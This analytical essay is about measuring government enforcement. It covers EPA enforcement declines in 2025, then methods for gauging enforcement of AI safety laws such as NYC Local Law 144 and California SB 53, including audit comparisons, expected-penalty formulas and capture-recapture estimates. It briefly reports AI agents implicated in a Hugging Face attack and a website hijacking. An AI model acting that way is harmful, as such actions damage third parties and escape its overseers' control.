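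The agency's preliminary figure for Trump's first year in office was lower, at nearly 12,000 monitoring activities. Monitoring may have slowed after the inauguration, or staff may not yet have entered all their records. Sellers and colleagues found declines in every inspection program they examined. Toxic substances inspections, for example, fell from 1,236 in 2024 to 772 in 2025. They expect these declines to lead to fewer new administrative cases in 2026.

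### How large the fall in lawsuits was

The second Trump administration filed 16 lawsuits, about a quarter as many as the 67 the Biden administration filed in its first year.

Some of the difference could be chance, since the number of lawsuits varies from year to year even when policy stays the same. If lawsuits arrive independently at a steady average rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/16 + 1/67), or about 0.28. This gives a 95 percent interval for the ratio of roughly 0.14 to 0.41.

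| Year compared with the 16 suits of 2025 | Suits filed | Ratio | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's first year | 67 | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.41 |
| First year of Trump's first term | 86 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| First year of Obama's second term | 127 | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.21 |

A ratio of 1 would mean no change, and all three intervals are well below that. They are probably too narrow, because lawsuits are not independent, and a single instruction from a senior official can delay many at once. If the true variance were four times the Poisson variance, the interval for the comparison with Biden would widen to between 0.08 and 0.71, which still indicates a fall.

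The number of lawsuits filed in 2025 is uncertain, because Sellers and colleagues give eight in their summary but 22 in the chart of cases filed. The watchdog group left out bankruptcy cases and orders for access to polluted sites, which may explain why it found fewer than 22 over a longer period. Even 22 lawsuits would be a drop from the 59 filed in the same part of 2024, with a ratio of 0.37 (interval 0.23 to 0.61).

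The Environmental Integrity Project took its figures for earlier years from the EPA's database alone. For 2025 it also searched court records, because the database is slow to list new cases. That search would mostly have added lawsuits to the 2025 total, so it is unlikely to explain the fall in lawsuits.

### How much the earlier trend explains

EPA lawsuits were already declining before Trump returned to office. Sellers and colleagues count 223 filed in 2009, the highest number since 2005. Their percentages imply averages of about 90 a year in Trump's first term and 62 under Biden, a decline of roughly seven a year. If that decline had continued, the EPA would have filed about 44 in 2025, twice the 22 that Sellers and colleagues counted. On this rough estimate, the earlier trend explains only part of the fall.

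The evidence from concluded court cases is much weaker, and alone it can't show whether fiscal 2025 was a break with the past. A straight line fitted to the EPA's figures for fiscal 2016 to 2024 drops by about five cases a year and predicts about 65 for fiscal 2025. The agency concluded 49, but the earlier years varied so much around the line that anything from about 26 to 104 would have been unsurprising.

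The same caution applies to the increase that the EPA emphasizes. The total number of cases it concluded had risen every year since fiscal 2020, when the pandemic began, from 1,600 to 1,851 in fiscal 2024. The rise in fiscal 2025 was larger than any of those, but it started from a low base compared with fiscal 2016, when the EPA concluded 2,354 cases.

A researcher who picks one measure after seeing the results can easily support either side. Sellers and colleagues reduce this risk by reporting 24 measures of EPA enforcement over about 20 years. On seven of them, 2025 was the EPA's weakest year, and on another seven it was the second weakest, after 2020. Some measures overlap, such as the percentages of cases with no penalty and with no compliance costs, so they are not 24 independent pieces of evidence.

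### Why the number fell

The ratio of 0.24 does not show why the government filed fewer lawsuits. A shortage of lawyers is one of several plausible explanations. At least a third of the lawyers in the Justice Department's environment division left within a year, according to an E&E News analysis cited by KPBS.

Enforcement can also change because of deliberate policy. In March 2025 the EPA's enforcement office told staff to get a political appointee's approval before taking any action that would unduly burden energy production. Staff also need the office's agreement to enforce any rule that the new administration is reconsidering, according to National Law Review's *EPA's Revised National Enforcement and Compliance Initiatives*. This second requirement lets political appointees hold back enforcement of an inherited rule long before the agency repeals it.

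A shortage of lawyers should reduce lawsuits of most kinds, while the March instruction should reduce energy cases the most. One year's 16 lawsuits are too few to divide into categories and test this well. The causes may also be connected, since a government that wants fewer lawsuits has less reason to replace the lawyers who leave.

The EPA's enforcement chief, Jeffrey Hall, told Bloomberg Law that the agency wants to correct clear violations as quickly as possible instead of concentrating on penalties. An administrative order that fixes a leak within months could protect people better than a lawsuit that takes years. Giles answers that large companies already know how to comply and that enforcement motivates them to do it. Earthjustice adds that administrative orders impose fewer requirements and lower penalties than court settlements, and that no judge supervises them.

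Counting cases cannot settle that disagreement. It would help to know how long violations last after each type of action, and whether the same companies break the law again.

### Whether pollution rose

Pollution does not necessarily rise when an agency files fewer lawsuits. Companies might keep complying because states or private groups can still sue them, or because they have already installed pollution-control equipment. They might instead comply less, but the effect on air and water could take years to appear.

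The EPA estimates that its fiscal 2025 cases will reduce, treat or eliminate 116 million pounds of pollutants, compared with 323 million for the year before. These estimates measure what the agency's cases require companies to do, not how much pollution they release. The estimate for fiscal 2022, when Biden was president, was even lower, at 95 million pounds.

The Environmental Integrity Project examined enforcement against known violators. In January 2026 the EPA's database listed 697 facilities with high-priority air violations dating back more than 34 months, and only 12 percent of them had faced formal enforcement by the EPA or a state in the past year. But the group gives no comparable figure for earlier years, and the database can keep listing a facility after it has fixed the problem. To find out whether pollution rose, researchers would need to compare measured emissions and air and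 water quality before and after the change of government.

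## Measuring the enforcement gap for AI safety rules

AI rules have no equivalent of the EPA's case database, which covers decades of enforcement, and outsiders have seldom tested how well officials enforce them. The most useful exception is New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software. University researchers looked for signs that employers were obeying it, and state auditors later repeated some of the city's checks. The law deals with discrimination, not catastrophic risk, but anyone measuring enforcement against frontier developers will face many of the same problems.

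### A hiring law that two mayors inherited

Local Law 144 applies to software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

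The New York City Council passed *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) on November 10, and the mayor returned it unsigned on December 13, according to the clerk's certificate. Mayor Bill de Blasio left office at the end of that month, before anyone had begun to enforce the law. Responsibility for it passed to Eric Adams and then, in January 2026, to Zohran Mamdani.

Under Adams, the city's stated position on enforcement was mild. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told a council committee that her agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, was not an expert in AI or discrimination. She said that de Blasio's administration had given the agency no new resources for the law, that the agency had received few complaints, and that it would continue with an "education-first approach". A fair measure of the enforcement gap compares the agency's record with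 that promise, not with the maximum penalties in the law.

### What job seekers could find

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites and job listings as an applicant would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer in October and November 2023, about four months after the city began enforcing the law. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

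| Employers searched | Number | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The figures do not show that 95 percent of employers were breaking the law, because an employer that doesn't use such software has nothing to audit. Even one that does may fall outside the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its score outweighs every other factor, is the only factor, or overrules a human judgment. Two companies could buy the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight its managers give the score, which outsiders cannot see.

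The researchers could count the employers that had complied, but could not tell how many of the others were required to, a problem they call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York to comply, so there would be no audit to find.

The posted audits may also give too favorable a picture. They report "impact ratios", which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in American employment law, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. An employer with a bad result has a reason not to post it, because it could help someone sue for discrimination.

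Null compliance should be a smaller problem for frontier AI laws because only a handful of companies train the largest models, and their revenue is usually well known. But outsiders cannot directly observe how much computing power a developer used, so they may still be unable to tell whether a particular model required a report.

### What the auditors found

The New York State Comptroller's auditors examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and identified at least 17 potential problems.

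If all 17 potential problems were real violations and included the one the city found, the city caught about 6 percent of them. The true figure could be higher, because nobody has established that each potential problem broke the law. One company can also have several problems, so 17 problems don't mean that half the companies were at fault.

The auditors also tested whether the public could complain by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the agency responsible. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt for a consulting firm that works on bias audits, says one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The small number of complaints Mayuga had mentioned was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

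Neither check covered employers that had posted nothing. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, so they were probably more diligent than most. The comparison therefore measures how well the city examined the documents it had, not how many employers ignored the law.

The city told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of their 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had identified.

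*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the auditors think the law allows it. If the auditors are right, the city could have done more but chose to wait for complaints.

### A procedure for measuring the gap

The New York checks suggest a method for other AI rules:

1. Record the government's stated position on the rule, with exact words, dates and archived copies.
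2. List the separate duties that the rule creates.
3. Choose indicators of enforcement for each duty.
4. Fix the baseline, meaning the period and counts used for comparison, before the new government takes office.
5. Measure the same indicators afterwards and compare them with both the baseline and the stated position.

A stated position is useful only if it leads to a prediction. An "education first" approach should lead to guidance and warnings but few fines, while a promise of aggressive enforcement should lead to more demands for documents within months and more cases within a year or two. Writing these predictions down in advance stops a researcher from later picking whichever indicator makes the government look best or worst.

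Separating the duties matters because an agency can become tougher overall and still neglect one law. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment of over $3 million against an employment agency, both in the first weeks of Mamdani's term. None of the cases it lists involves Local Law 144, the city's law on hiring software. A count of all the agency's penalties would show a large change under the new mayor but would not measure enforcement of that law.

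California's SB 53 creates at least six duties that a researcher could track separately. The table takes the law's text from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Only large developers have to publish and follow a framework and summarize risks from internal use. The other duties apply to all frontier developers, except that the ban on false statements about following a framework covers only large ones.

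| Duty | What outsiders can check | What officials could count |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it is online, and when it changes | Questions to developers about gaps |
| Follow the framework | Company reports, leaks and outside tests | Demands for documents, investigations |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Whether it appears by the release date | Missing reports that officials pursue |
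| Summarize risks from internal use, normally every three months | Almost nothing | Summaries received and overdue |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Incidents that become public | Reports received, days taken to review them |
| Make no materially false statements about risks or compliance | Statements that later evidence contradicts | Cases and penalties |

The risk summaries would be an unusually good indicator because the state knows how many to expect. If five large developers each owe one every three months, the state should receive 20 a year. A total of 12 would mean that developers were late, had told the state in writing that they had chosen longer intervals, or had done no assessments to summarize. Officials could publish that total without revealing what the summaries contain.

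New York City already has a baseline for Local Law 144 from before its latest change of mayor. Researchers could repeat the test calls and have independent reviewers recheck another set of the city's decisions. If most calls now reached the agency, the improvement would not necessarily be due to Mayor Mamdani's administration, because the agency had promised to fix its complaint system before he took office, in its response to the audit published in December 2025.

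### What a violation costs on average

A company deciding whether to obey a rule has reason to consider how likely a penalty is as well as how large. A simple formula gives the expected cost of a violation, which is the average penalty over many similar violations:

expected cost = chance of detection × chance of action once detected × penalty

Suppose California detects half of all violations of SB 53, acts on 40 percent of those it detects and always obtains the maximum penalty of $1 million. The expected penalty for a violation is then 0.5 × 0.4 × $1 million, or $200,000. If a new attorney general acts on only 4 percent of detected violations, the expected penalty falls to $20,000, even though the law and the detection rate have not changed.

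Each indicator mostly tracks one part of the formula.

| Part of the formula | Indicators | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | Technical staff, information demands, reports received, results of test complaints | More reports may mean more violations, not better detection |
| Chance of action once detected | Cases opened as a share of known violations, time to act | Officials may settle a problem informally and leave no record |
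| Penalty | Average penalty, share of the legal maximum, terms of court orders | One large case can dominate the average |

The audit of Local Law 144 gives a rough estimate of the first factor. If the city finds one problem in 17, a violation that lasts 100 days at $500 a day carries $50,000 in penalties but has an expected cost of about $2,900, even if the city penalizes every problem it finds. The expected cost is even lower for an employer whose documents the city never reviews. The maximum total is also unclear because the law does not specify whether each job posting, applicant or tool counts as a separate violation.

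The formula leaves out bad publicity, legal fees and court orders, which may worry a large developer more than a $1 million penalty. The chance of action also depends on later governments, which may still have time to sue. Companies have to guess at these probabilities, so an official who privately reassures them can lower the cost they expect before any indicator changes.

### Too few cases to count

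Enforcement of frontier AI rules is hard to measure because the rules are new, cover few companies and generate mostly confidential reports. Even a diligent enforcer may bring only one or two cases a year, so a year without any is weak evidence that policy has changed.

If enforcement actions occur independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, as the EPA's lawsuits do. The chance of no actions is e⁻ʳᵗ, where r is the average number of actions per year and t is the time in years. An agency that averages two actions a year has a 13.5 percent chance (e⁻²) of taking none in a given year. That chance falls below 5 percent, a common threshold for statistical significance, after about 18 months without an action.

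| Usual actions a year | Chance of none in one year | Time with none before the chance falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 6 years |
| 1 | 37% | 3 years |
| 2 | 13.5% | 18 months |
| 6 | 0.2% | 6 months |

If previous governments enforced a rule once every two years on average, there is a 13.5 percent chance that a new government would go a full four-year term without enforcing it, even with no change in policy.

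These figures assume the researcher knows the usual rate of enforcement actions, but a new law provides only a rough estimate. Suppose the estimate of two a year comes from four actions in the previous government's last two years. If nothing has changed, each of the four was equally likely to fall anywhere in those two years or the period since. After 18 months with no new actions, the chance that all four would fall in the first two years is (2 ÷ 3.5)⁴, or about 11 percent. That chance falls below 5 percent after roughly 27 months without a new action, rather than 18.

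Waiting for cases to stop completely also misses smaller declines. If the true rate falls from two cases a year to one, the chance of at least one case in the next 18 months is still 78 percent. And if the earlier government never brought a case, as with the AI Diffusion Rule, no number of later years without one can show a decline. For the same reason, an interrupted time series will not work for most AI rules yet.

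One way around this is to count earlier and more frequent steps, such as demands for information. If an office normally sends 30 separate demands a year, it would send 15 or fewer by chance in less than 1 percent of years. But regulators often send such demands in batches, as the European Commission did in August 2026, so 30 letters may reflect only two or three decisions.

Researchers can also follow each known incident from start to finish. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI acknowledged its models' part in the Hugging Face attack on July 21, 2026. California's attorney general sued 118 days later, on November 16, using older laws rather than SB 53. One case is a weak baseline, but a future attorney general who took no action on a similar attack for two years would have to explain the difference. With so few companies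 involved, reading every case closely may be more informative than any statistical test.

### Estimating incidents that nobody reported

A regulator's count of incidents depends on what developers choose to report. If someone else independently compiles a second list, the overlap gives an estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

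Suppose a regulator receives reports of 12 incidents in a year. Journalists and researchers, working separately, find 10 incidents, including 4 of those 12. The regulator knew about 4 of the 10, or 40 percent. If it knew about 40 percent of all incidents, the total is 12 ÷ 0.4, or 30. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the number of incidents on both: 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30.

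| | Found independently | Not found independently | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to the regulator | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Not reported | 6 | 12 (estimated) | 18 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The two lists together contain 18 different incidents, so about 12 more appear on neither. Adding the 6 that only outsiders found, developers failed to report about 18. Because the numbers are so small, one more match between the lists would lower the estimated total from 30 to 24, and one fewer would raise it to 40. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of about 28, with a rough 95 percent range from 18, the number already known, to 41.

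The method also depends on four assumptions, all of which could easily fail for AI incidents.

- Appearing on one list does not affect an incident's chance of appearing on the other. If press coverage pushes a developer to report, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. If journalists look only for incidents that companies have hidden, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.
- On at least one of the lists, every incident has the same chance of appearing. In practice, dramatic incidents are more likely to end up on both.
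- Both lists cover the same period and use the same definition. The Hugging Face attack would be on any journalist's list, but California said that OpenAI did not have to report it.
- Whoever compares the lists can recognize the same incident on both. Missed matches make the estimate too high.

The estimate can be far off when some incidents are more likely to be found than others. Suppose there were actually 60 incidents, 10 of them conspicuous and 50 obscure. Each list includes 60 percent of the conspicuous ones, but the regulator's list includes only 12 percent of the obscure ones and the outsiders' list only 8 percent. On average, the lists would again contain 12 and 10 incidents, with about 4 in common. The formula would still give about 30, half the true number.

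Material for an independent list exists. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack five days before OpenAI did, and Mission Local mentions a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to an undisclosed hijacking of a German website in May. Watchdog groups also look for broken promises. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards required by its own safety framework. That allegation concerns a possible violation of SB 53, not an incident, so it belongs on a separate list.

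Independent investigators often depend on the company's cooperation. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the Hugging Face attack. It limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A list of incidents built from investigations like these will miss those at companies that refuse access.

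### What California will publish

The first regular data on frontier AI incidents should come from the yearly report that SB 53 requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services to send to the legislature and the governor. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of due dates, gives January 1, 2027, as the first deadline.

The reports are well timed to measure the effect of a change of government. The first should cover 2026, the law's first year and Governor Newsom's last, and the next should cover Governor Becerra's first year. Attorney General Bonta stays in office throughout. Because the governor's office receives the reports and the attorney general brings the cases, the new governor will have more influence over whether violations are detected than over whether the state acts on them.

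The reports will contain less than a researcher would want. The section, as published on Counsel Stack, calls for "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents the office has reviewed. It does not require the office to publish how many reports it received, how long it took to review them or whether anyone investigated. If the office fell behind, the number of reviewed incidents would drop even if developers reported as many as before. The reports must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

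A count of zero would be especially hard to interpret. Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth, on deceptive models, is difficult to prove. Mission Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

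Outsiders could not use the yearly report for the two-list method, because they could not match its anonymous incidents with those they had found themselves. They cannot request the original reports either. Developers can file incident reports and risk summaries confidentially through the state's submissions page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and SB 53 exempts both from California's public records law. But the state may share incident reports with the legislature or other agencies, whose officials could compare the lists and publish only the three totals, without identifying anyone.

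Employee reports and unredacted safety documents may also help measure the gap. From 2027, the attorney general must publish similar yearly information about safety concerns reported by AI company employees. If many employees reported problems while their employers reported no incidents, that would be a reason to look closer, although employees may also raise concerns that fall short of an incident. A developer that blacks out part of a published safety document must keep the full version for five years, so a later attorney general could check what a predecessor had not asked to see.

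New York and Illinois could eventually provide a comparison. Because the three states define incidents the same way, a developer subject to all three laws should generally report the same incident to each state. If the states' counts differed widely, the most likely causes would be differences in how officials handled the reports or in how strictly developers expected each state to enforce its law.

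### Other explanations for a fall in cases

Enforcement cases may fall after an election because companies are obeying the rule more, not because of the new government's views. If so, independently discovered incidents should also become rarer, and auditors who recheck a sample of companies should find fewer problems. Better compliance is a poor explanation if cases fall while outsiders keep finding as many violations as before.

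Officials may also lack evidence strong enough for court. This is a serious possibility for frontier AI, where proving a violation may depend on a developer's internal messages and on experts who can interpret them. In that case, officials would still demand documents and open investigations, but they would close more investigations without bringing a case. If they have stopped requesting documents, weak evidence is a less plausible explanation for the lack of cases.

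Lack of staff would probably slow work on many rules at once and lengthen the time between a report and a decision. The New York agency blamed limited resources for its weak enforcement of Local Law 144, and Mayuga's testimony supports that explanation. But she was describing a decision by de Blasio's administration, and Adams had been mayor for more than three years when she testified. To distinguish a lack of resources from a choice to enforce weakly, a researcher would check whether the government had asked for more money, filled its vacancies and used the help already available. The state auditors found that the agency had seldom consulted the city's technology office when it reviewed bias audits.

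Finally, the rule may cover different conduct or companies than it did before. If the legislature adds losses of control to the incidents that developers must report, as Newsom wants, California's count could jump even if models behave no worse and officials are no stricter. An aging compute threshold could lower the count. SB 53 also lets the emergency services office accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's. If the federal government adopts one, some reports could disappear from California's figures.

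When an amendment changes the definition of an incident, officials can keep the figures comparable by counting incidents under both the old and new definitions for a year or two. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy. That evidence will be much less useful if figures from before and after each amendment can't be compared.

### Searching for two names

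Federal records have a simpler version of this problem. Under Executive Order 14434, new executive branch documents use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If agencies published ten enforcement notices about AI in the quarter before the order and ten in the quarter after, and eight of the later ones used the new term, a search for the old term would find ten notices and then two. Enforcement would appear to fall by 80 percent even though the number of notices had not changed.

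Researchers need to search for both terms and for the abbreviations "AI" and "SI". Searching by company name, case number or the section of law at issue is safer, because the order did not change those. State governments still write "artificial intelligence", so searching for that phrase alone would also make enforcement appear to move from the federal government to the states.
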